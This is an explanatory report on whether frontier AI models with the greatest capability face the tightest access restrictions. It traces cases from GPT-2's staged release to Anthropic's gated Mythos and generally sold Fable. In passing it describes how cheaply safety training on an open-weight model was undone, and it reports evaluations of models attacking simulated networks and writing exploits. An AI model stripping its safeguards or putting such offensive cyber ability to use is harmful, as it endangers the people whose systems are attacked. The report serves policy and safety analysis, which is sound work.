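# Whether the most capable AI models are released under the tightest access restrictions

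## What the claim means and how access and capability are measured

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. Their developers decide who may use each one and on what terms. Some are available for anyone to download. Others run only on the developer's computers and are open either to any paying customer or only to approved organisations. A few are never released outside the company that built them. Whether these restrictions tighten as capability rises is an empirical question, but it has more than one meaning, and the answer depends on which is meant.

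In late 2026, the strongest model on public sale is Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic. Any customer can use it, for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos have to apply. Leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. The claim is therefore difficult to assess, because people can cite Mythos and the unreleased models as evidence that capability and restriction go together, or Fable as evidence that they don't.

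### Four states of access

A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on. A developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which is called hosted access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) traces this difference to software being both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, through hosting, without seeing that information.

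Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or block certain requests, or hand them to a weaker model. They are much more robust when a model is hosted than when users can download it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A safeguard on a downloadable model is therefore more like a default setting that users can change than a restriction.

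For a would-be user, a model is in one of four states. Under general release, any customer in the countries the provider supports can use the model, with or without safeguards, and open-weight models are the extreme case. Under gated access, only users approved by the developer or a government can use it, often through a trusted-access programme, which is a standing scheme that vets applicants and gives them models or capabilities withheld from others. An internal-only model is available only to the company that built it. In an unauthorised leak, someone obtains the weights, or gets into a hosted model, without the developer's permission. A leak defeats the restriction without changing the access rules, so it helps to distinguish nominal restriction (what the rules forbid) from effective restriction (whether excluded people in fact lack the capability).

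### Where the scale comes from

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) strongly influenced the idea that access comes in degrees. It sets out six levels, based on systems publicised between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are public too. Gating is a separate choice that can apply to hosted or downloadable models, though Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable because approved users can pass the files on.

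The levels do not all describe the same aspect of a release. "Staged" refers to its schedule, "API" to its interface, and gating to who gets access. Solaiman also classified each system by its original release, so GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, counts as staged although anyone can download it today. A model's position on the gradient therefore depends on the date used to classify it.

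Even so, the gradient showed an early version of the claimed pattern. Among the language models Solaiman charted, those with fewer than six billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights, then a common stand-in for capability) were mostly towards the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Solaiman cautioned that powerful models may need more safeguards, but that large companies, which tended to keep their models closed, also built most of the powerful ones. Her chart therefore cannot separate the effect of a model's capability from the effect of who made it.

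Shevlane wrote about how control works once a developer has chosen to share a model. His term "structured access" means a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and a system. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, either by vetting users or through the software's design. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them.

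Shevlane's example of what goes wrong without hosting is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online got the full system, and everyone else got no working chatbot. The makers had no way to allow only the harmless uses. Hosting gives developers that control. Shevlane's main case was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API with limits on permitted applications. This matters a good deal to the question of whether strong models are restricted, because a developer that hosts its best model can sell it to everyone and still withhold part of what it can do.

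Toh and Jain propose a principle of "proportionate accessibility", under which access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Independent bodies would assign each system to a tier. Because the principle describes how access ought to work, even wide support for it would not be evidence that developers behave this way.

### What a restriction can restrict

"Restricted" can mean at least five things, the most visible being limits on who may use the model. When Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos in September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable was generally available, while Mythos was limited to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences.

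A model can also be restricted in which requests it serves. In Anthropic's coding tool, flagged requests to Fable 5, the version from June, went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The API refused such requests unless the customer had switched on a fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Customers paying for the strongest public model therefore got either a weaker model or no answer on those topics.

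A third dimension is whether access can be withdrawn. A provider can shut off a hosted model and later restore it, but nobody can recall published weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut off after the US government imposed export controls, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they returned on 1 July. A fourth dimension is where a model is sold, which export controls also affect. The last is how long access stays restricted. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from giving only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos-class models to selling a public version in less than three months.

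A model can be open on one of these dimensions and closed on another. Fable is available to everyone but refuses some requests, while Mythos refuses requests less often but is unavailable to most people. Strictly, one model is more restricted than another only if it is at least as closed on every dimension and more closed on at least one, so neither Mythos nor Fable is more restricted than the other. Most comparisons consider only who may use a model. That is a reasonable shortcut, but it leaves out request-level safeguards, which developers use to restrict many of the models they sell.

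Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that releasing a component does not make it accessible, and that assessments of access should also consider resourcing, technical usability and utility. No company controls who can use Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, but running it on one's own hardware took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost $200,000 or more, not including servers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic keeps, cost $3 per million tokens of input, compared with $5 for Llama through hosted services. In early 2025, Claude would have been easier for a student to use, while Llama would have been easier for a company that wanted to retrain a model on private data.

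Transparency, meaning what a developer discloses about a model, is separate from access. Solaiman's gradient distinguishes the model itself from documents that help outsiders assess its risks and from materials that help them replicate it, and Shevlane warns against equating structured access with secrecy. Anthropic gated access to Mythos 5 but still published a system card for it, which is a report on a model's tests and risks. GPT-5 went on general sale, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has only a figure marked "Speculative" for the computing power used to train it.

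### Measuring capability

Developers and outside testers measure models with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a score. A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over time, since models soon get nearly everything right and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that DeepMind paid for, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

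score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and two units above, 88%. The researchers then searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the sets of tests overlap, two models that never took the same benchmark still end up on one scale.

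The published index uses the same idea on a scale that is easier to read. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The index seems to track something real. In the Rosetta Stone study, the capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from different benchmarks.

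Epoch AI's scores separate models less well at the very top. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 (uncertainty interval 155.4 to 165.8), and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6 (154.4 to 164.9). When Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported its score as 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. An argument that depends on whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro was "the most capable model" therefore relies on a one-point difference.

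The larger problem is that a model's capability varies by task. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and their prediction errors show it. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on an image-based benchmark where Gemini models did better than predicted. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the word "jagged" for systems that manage hard tasks but fail at some easier ones. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI and still be excellent in its field. Restrictions often target skill in a particular risky field, such as finding software flaws or designing proteins, so a general score may be the wrong variable.

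The two measures diverge most clearly in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI put on general sale the same month, was two or three months ahead. On the general index, the two companies' best public models were one point apart in June. The comparison is rough because it uses different models from each family, but a general ranking would not have shown most of the gap.

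Domain scores have limits too. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that every domain score is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can reveal a sudden jump but not whether security skills are growing faster than others in the long run. A model's ability can also vary within a domain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow security tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks.

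Restricted access also makes capability harder to measure. Outside testers of Fable 5 had to choose between scoring the model alone and scoring what a customer would get, including refusals and fallbacks. They could not test Mythos 5 independently at all. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it assigns a general score, and its data has no such score for the AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system that it lists as "Unreleased". Datasets of scored models therefore underrepresent the most restricted ones. If those are also the strongest, the link between capability and restriction will look weaker in the data than it is. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to the benchmarks, which would make open models look closer in capability to closed ones than they are. Both errors would make the evidence for the claim look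 weaker, by an unknown amount.

### Four versions of the claim

The broadest version of the claim is that, across all models on a given date, the more capable a model is, the tighter its access. A ranking by ECI in which access narrows towards the top would support it. Weak models with restricted access would count against it, as would a top-ranked model on general sale. The result depends heavily on which models are ranked. Fable's first place in June among models that outsiders can score counts against this version, but the top of the ranking is very different when internal-only models are included.

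A second version of the claim compares models from a single developer, which avoids the confusion in Solaiman's chart between a model's capability and the kind of company that built it. In this version, a company gives its best model to fewer people than its second best. This is false for a company that sells its flagship to everyone or restricts its small models just as tightly. Mythos and Fable are hard to place because capability can be defined in two ways. If it belongs to the underlying model, the two are equally capable, so capability cannot explain the difference in access. If it means what a user can get the product to do, Mythos, the gated product, is more capable in the fields where Fable's safeguards apply.

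Applied over time, the claim is that access tightens as models improve. Access to a fixed level of capability has widened, since anyone can now download models far more capable than GPT-2. The claim should therefore be tested on the frontier models of each date, by checking whether newer ones start with fewer users or stay restricted for longer than their predecessors did. Restrictions that lift within weeks, or a run of frontier models that go on general sale on their first day, would be evidence against it. Even a clear trend would not show the cause, because laws and competition have changed over the same years.

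In the last version of the claim, developers restrict models because of domain capability, meaning skill in a dangerous field, rather than general capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This fits the last version, although the companies limited requests and did not shut users out. The version would fail if developers restricted models with no unusual skill in any dangerous field, or sold a leading model in such a field without safeguards. General and domain capability usually rise together, so most releases don't help distinguish this version from the first. The informative cases are models whose general and domain capability differ, such as a specialised biology model with a modest general score that its developer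 still restricts.

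## Staged and limited releases from 2019 to 2025

### GPT-2, one size at a time

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters.

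In February, OpenAI did not say that the other versions of GPT-2 would follow, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a plan to release larger versions step by step, which MIT Technology Review described as a revised stance. OpenAI's later account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), instead describes staging as the method from the start. The 355-million-parameter version came out in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model on 5 November, the date of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

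In the meantime OpenAI let four research organisations study the versions it was withholding, under contract or through a secure interface. The standard agreement barred them from using the model commercially or passing it on, and required them to send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it. So for part of 2019 the full GPT-2 was under gated access.

The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. Text from larger versions was also harder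 to detect. A simple classifier correctly sorted human from machine text 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

OpenAI also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. Some people discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly while the February announcement was in the news, but they seemed to have little technical skill, and OpenAI found no one actually doing it. Solaiman and colleagues caution that well-resourced groups, such as state-backed ones, are much harder to observe. The lack of observed misuse could also mean either that the full model was never very dangerous or that withholding it worked, since the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months.

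The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics working on language had reacted largely negatively, and that some accused OpenAI of withholding the model for publicity. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised how it had done so.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November, other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2, so many people had another route to a similar capability. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model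 delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability.

The claim that stronger models are harder to get holds almost perfectly within the GPT-2 family, because OpenAI released each larger model later. Across developers, the claim held in February, when GPT-2 produced better text than public models did. It no longer held by November, when the public could download larger models than the one OpenAI was still withholding.

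### Waiting lists and unreleased models, 2020 to 2022

With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its best language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and from 11 June 2020 people could apply to use it through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for hosting the model, only the last of which concerned danger: selling access would pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run the model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused it.

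Even after a customer got off the waiting list, OpenAI reviewed any product they built on GPT-3 before they could launch it, asking how risky it was, who would use it and how freely those users could generate text. By September the API had attracted tens of thousands of applications, according to OpenAI (2020), which licensed the model to Microsoft the same month. The waiting list lasted a little over seventeen months, until 18 November 2021, nearly twice as long as the staged release of GPT-2. When OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries, it credited better safeguards, including a free content filter. From then on, it mainly restricted what developers could do with GPT-3 rather than who could use it. The list of banned content it published at the time included adult material, because the company's system couldn't yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable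 ones.

GPT-3's release supports the claim less clearly than GPT-2's does. OpenAI's strongest model was much harder to get than its predecessor, which anyone could download. But the smaller, weaker models in the API had the same waiting list, so access did not vary with capability within the GPT-3 family. Björkegren (2026) also notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that some observers at the time preferred a commercial explanation, since the secrecy began just as the models became worth money. GPT-3 was both more capable and more valuable than GPT-2, and its release history alone can't show which difference led to the tighter restrictions.

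Google was even more restrictive with Imagen, a model that generates images from text. In May 2022 its researchers described the model in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), but they released neither the code nor a public demo. They worried about harassment and misinformation, and about the training data, because an audit of one of the datasets had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Their own tests also suggested that Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

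By Google's measurements, Imagen was the best model of its kind. On a standard measure of how far generated images depart from real ones, where lower is better, it scored 7.27 against 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Human raters comparing images made from 200 prompts also preferred Imagen to both DALL-E 2 and Latent Diffusion, the research model from which Stability AI's Stable Diffusion descended. OpenAI gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL-E 2 in the spring of 2022. It opened the model to everyone that September, when DALL-E 2 had over 1.5 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion first as a hosted version and then as downloadable weights, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted launch.

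Image models in mid-2022 are therefore about the best example of the broad version of the claim. The strongest model was unreleased, the next had a waiting list, and a weaker one was due to be openly downloadable. But as in Solaiman's chart, the companies differed as well as the models. Google had a search business and a reputation to protect, while Stability AI was a start-up trying to get noticed.

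In 2022, Google offered LaMDA, its conversational model, through an app called AI Test Kitchen rather than putting it on general release. The app had a rotating set of narrow demos. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to explore it. Google was still taking registrations country by country that October, when the app reached New Zealand (Google, 2022).

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT because of ‘risk’*, which relayed a CNBC report. They were worried that the system would give convincing but wrong answers. A weaker chatbot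 would presumably make more mistakes, so Google's caution looks more like a policy towards chatbots in general than a response to how capable its LaMDA model was.

### On sale from the first day

ChatGPT was free and open to the public, and within months the main developers were also selling access to their best models. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 to anyone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. The same day, Google opened an API for its PaLM language models to selected developers, starting with a small, efficient version. For the next two and a half years, most flagship launches followed OpenAI's pattern of opening the model to anyone who paid.

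| Model | Announced | Who could use it that day | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers | API access, by waiting list; image input, limited to one partner |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | Paying subscribers and API customers | No separate vetting for the model |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Paying subscribers and API customers | Certain requests about weapons |
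| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | All ChatGPT users, including free ones, and API customers | Certain requests about biology; some API features, without an identity check |

GPT-4 is the least clear case. Fortune (2023) described its first users as a "limited set", and developers who wanted the model in their own products had to queue. OpenAI attributed the queue to computing capacity, saying it would let people in gradually "to balance capacity with demand". By July 2023, millions of developers had asked for access. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced access for every API customer with a record of successful payments. A shortage of chips makes the strongest model the hardest to get, since it is usually the most expensive to run. But that restriction disappears when the company buys more hardware, so it is weak evidence that developers treat strong models as dangerous.

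Anthropic reversed the order of a staged release with Claude 3. It put Opus, the largest of the three models, on sale immediately and released Haiku, the smallest, about a week later. Free users only had access to Sonnet, the middle model. In these years, price was the most common barrier between users of the second-best models and the best ones, but a $20 subscription is a low barrier, and OpenAI removed it for GPT-5, subject to usage limits.

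In two exceptions, a company gave its best model to fewer people than its second best for two to four months. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and released the weaker Gemini Pro immediately, but it ran further safety checks on Ultra and did not sell it to the public until February 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and invited safety researchers to apply for early access. A smaller version, o3-mini, went on sale in January 2025 and o3 itself in April. Launch dates also don't reflect models that companies had built but not released, such as those that reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad before anyone could buy them.

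Releases of announced models from 2019 to 2025, however, are mostly evidence against the claim that access tightens as models improve. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full and seventeen months to drop the waiting list for GPT-3. GPT-4 reached subscribers on the first day and API customers in under four months, and GPT-5 reached everyone at once, although each model was much stronger than the one before.

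The claim is more accurate when applied to model weights. After GPT-2, OpenAI published no language model's weights until its gpt-oss models of August 2025, which were weaker than GPT-5. Meta at first offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but they leaked within days, and the company made Llama 2 openly downloadable that July. Open-weight models multiplied after that, but Björkegren found that they tended to be further from the frontier than closed ones. Through 2025, customers could usually pay to use the strongest model, but the models available for download were weaker.

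### Restricting requests and users

Once developers sold their best models to everyone, they had to build any further restrictions into the product, as they were already doing by the time of GPT-4. OpenAI spent six months adjusting GPT-4 before launch and had more than 50 outside experts try to get harmful responses from it. It used their findings, for example, to train the model to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the less capable GPT-3.5 to comply with a request for forbidden content.

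When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a stricter set of protections for the first time. It had not confirmed that the model had passed one of the company's safety thresholds, but it could not rule this out. Separate classifiers, small programs that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, blocked a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that a thief would have trouble copying such large files unnoticed.

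Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model that Anthropic launched on the same day, did not get these protections. This comparison within one developer therefore supports the claim, provided that "restricted" refers to limits on requests rather than on who can use the model. Almost nobody lost access to Opus 4, and a customer who wanted help with code would have had no reason to notice the protections. The result also fits the version of the claim about domain capability, since Anthropic acted on the model's possible knowledge of weapons and did not restrict its other skills.

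In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations that used its API to verify their identity before they could get certain advanced models and features. Someone had to submit a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. For o3, unverified customers could lose functions such as streaming, which shows an answer as the model writes it, and summaries of the model's reasoning. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers could use o3 without showing any document. The check was stricter for stronger models, as the claim predicts, but it applied to API users, who can send many requests by program and collect the answers to train a rival model.

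Of the products OpenAI announced in these years, it restricted Voice Engine most tightly. In March 2024 the company described it as a small model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave it to a handful of partners, who had to get the consent of anyone whose voice they copied, and said it might never release the tool widely, citing the danger of impersonation in an election year. A year later Voice Engine was still in limited preview, while GPT-4, which was far more capable in general, had been on sale the whole time.

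OpenAI also released part of Voice Engine. Any API customer could buy the preset voices the model produced, but the company withheld the ability to copy a particular person's voice. The model's skill in one risky field explains that decision better than its general capability does. Other companies, such as ElevenLabs, were already selling voice cloning to the public, so the restriction limited access only to OpenAI's version.

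## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable: one model under two levels of access

OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, a small model, because of one risky skill. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic did the same with its strongest general-purpose model. Anthropic (2026) called Claude Mythos Preview its most capable frontier model to date, with a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best, Claude Opus 4.6. Only organisations Anthropic selected could use it, while anyone could still buy access to the Opus models. For nine weeks, this was a clear example of a leading developer placing the tightest access restrictions on its most capable model. On 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, and since then it has mostly restricted certain uses of its best model instead of access to the model itself.

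### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of computer security risks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain important software to find and fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

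The company expected this head start to be short. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other developers would release comparable models within six to eighteen months. At launch, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but that it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of this class "at scale". It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to test on a weaker Opus model. It did not set a date for wider access.

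Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The company had used it internally and shared it with an even smaller group, whose feedback persuaded it to launch the model through a restricted programme. This makes the April decision a little harder to interpret, because Anthropic gave dozens of organisations access to a model it could have kept internal, even though access was narrower than in an ordinary product launch.

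The case doesn't separate general capability from domain capability either. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that Anthropic attributed the model's security skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and had not trained it specifically to find flaws. Mythos Preview was therefore both the company's best model overall and its most dangerous one in cybersecurity. Anthropic's stated reasons for restricting it concern only the danger, which favours the domain version of the claim. But a company that restricted its best model for any other reason would have produced the same pattern of access.

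No written rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the capability levels at which leading developers promise extra precautions and found that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy had no such level for cybersecurity. An earlier version had mentioned the risk without defining a threshold, and the February version dropped the category. The restriction was therefore a judgement about one model. That is weaker evidence of a systematic link between capability and restriction than a rule would be, because nothing committed the company to treating the next equally capable model the same way.

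### Who could use it

Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. It named twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were three large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could use the model for defensive work, such as looking for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for this work and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

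Partners reached the model through Anthropic's API or large cloud providers, so nobody received the weights. In Shevlane's terms for structured access, Anthropic tightly controlled both the model's use and its reproduction.

All the launch partners were headquartered in the United States, and Mosk, who studied how the programme affected software security, stresses that Anthropic did not choose them at random. They are among the largest producers of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment on which other firms rely. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. Chinese and Russian firms could never join, but Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models, so their exclusion is weak evidence of how tightly it restricted Mythos Preview in particular. Independent researchers who search other companies' software for flaws, often for a reward, are a better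 example, because they could buy Opus but had no access to Mythos Preview.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, and each had to meet security requirements before starting. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

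That brought the total to roughly 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security capabilities. By that estimate, the programme left out nearly everyone with a legitimate use for the model.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Two government institutes tested Mythos Preview, and how much better it was than models on public sale depended on the skill. If it had been only slightly better, its restriction would be weak evidence of how developers treat exceptional capability.

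The UK's AISI gave Mythos Preview exercises in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also ran it through a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could attack a well-defended system.

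Those first results probably understate what Anthropic's partners had. Epoch AI explains that outside testers evaluated two versions, an early one and a much stronger one that partners received in April. In May, AISI reported that a newer version completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no earlier model had completed that simulation. The two versions also partly explain the disagreement at the time over whether Anthropic was exaggerating. The early version was about as good at security tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, so people who had seen only the early version's scores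 had reason to be unimpressed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Mythos Preview with two models that the public could buy. The table shows some of the scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, and CTF-Archive is a set of hacking puzzles.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
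|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (security) | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (security) | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software) | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's best public model on all five tests. It had a large lead over GPT-5.5 on only one, ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 scored higher on the hacking puzzles and one of the science tests. The claim therefore held within Anthropic but was much weaker across developers. Anyone could buy a rival model of similar general ability, but not one that matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits. CAISI switched off the companies' filters for these tests, so an ordinary GPT-5.5 customer would have got less of this kind of help than the scores suggest.

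Anthropic's own measurements suggest a bigger jump in general capability. The company calculated a version of the ECI that included internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of these scores, reports that Anthropic's models had been improving at a steady rate until Mythos Preview. If the trend line is allowed to change slope at the release of Opus 4.5, the rate nearly doubles, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Outsiders cannot check this because only Anthropic has the internal benchmarks.

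Epoch AI was also unsure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, which Anthropic's announcement had emphasised more than its ability to exploit them. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was paying for a huge search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools the maintainers had already used, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared it to an elite human researcher.

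In April, only a restricted model could complete AISI's corporate simulation. By August, four closed models that had been released to the public had completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer was about to offer for download, completed it once in ten attempts. The testers had again turned off the filters on the American models. The safeguards on the publicly released models had by then become the main thing keeping this ability from the public.

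### The June split

Anthropic began to rely on safeguards of this kind on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general sale and released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's safeguards relied on classifiers, as Opus 4's had a year earlier, but Fable's covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to train another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which would still give the customer an answer but, Axios reported, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous requests.

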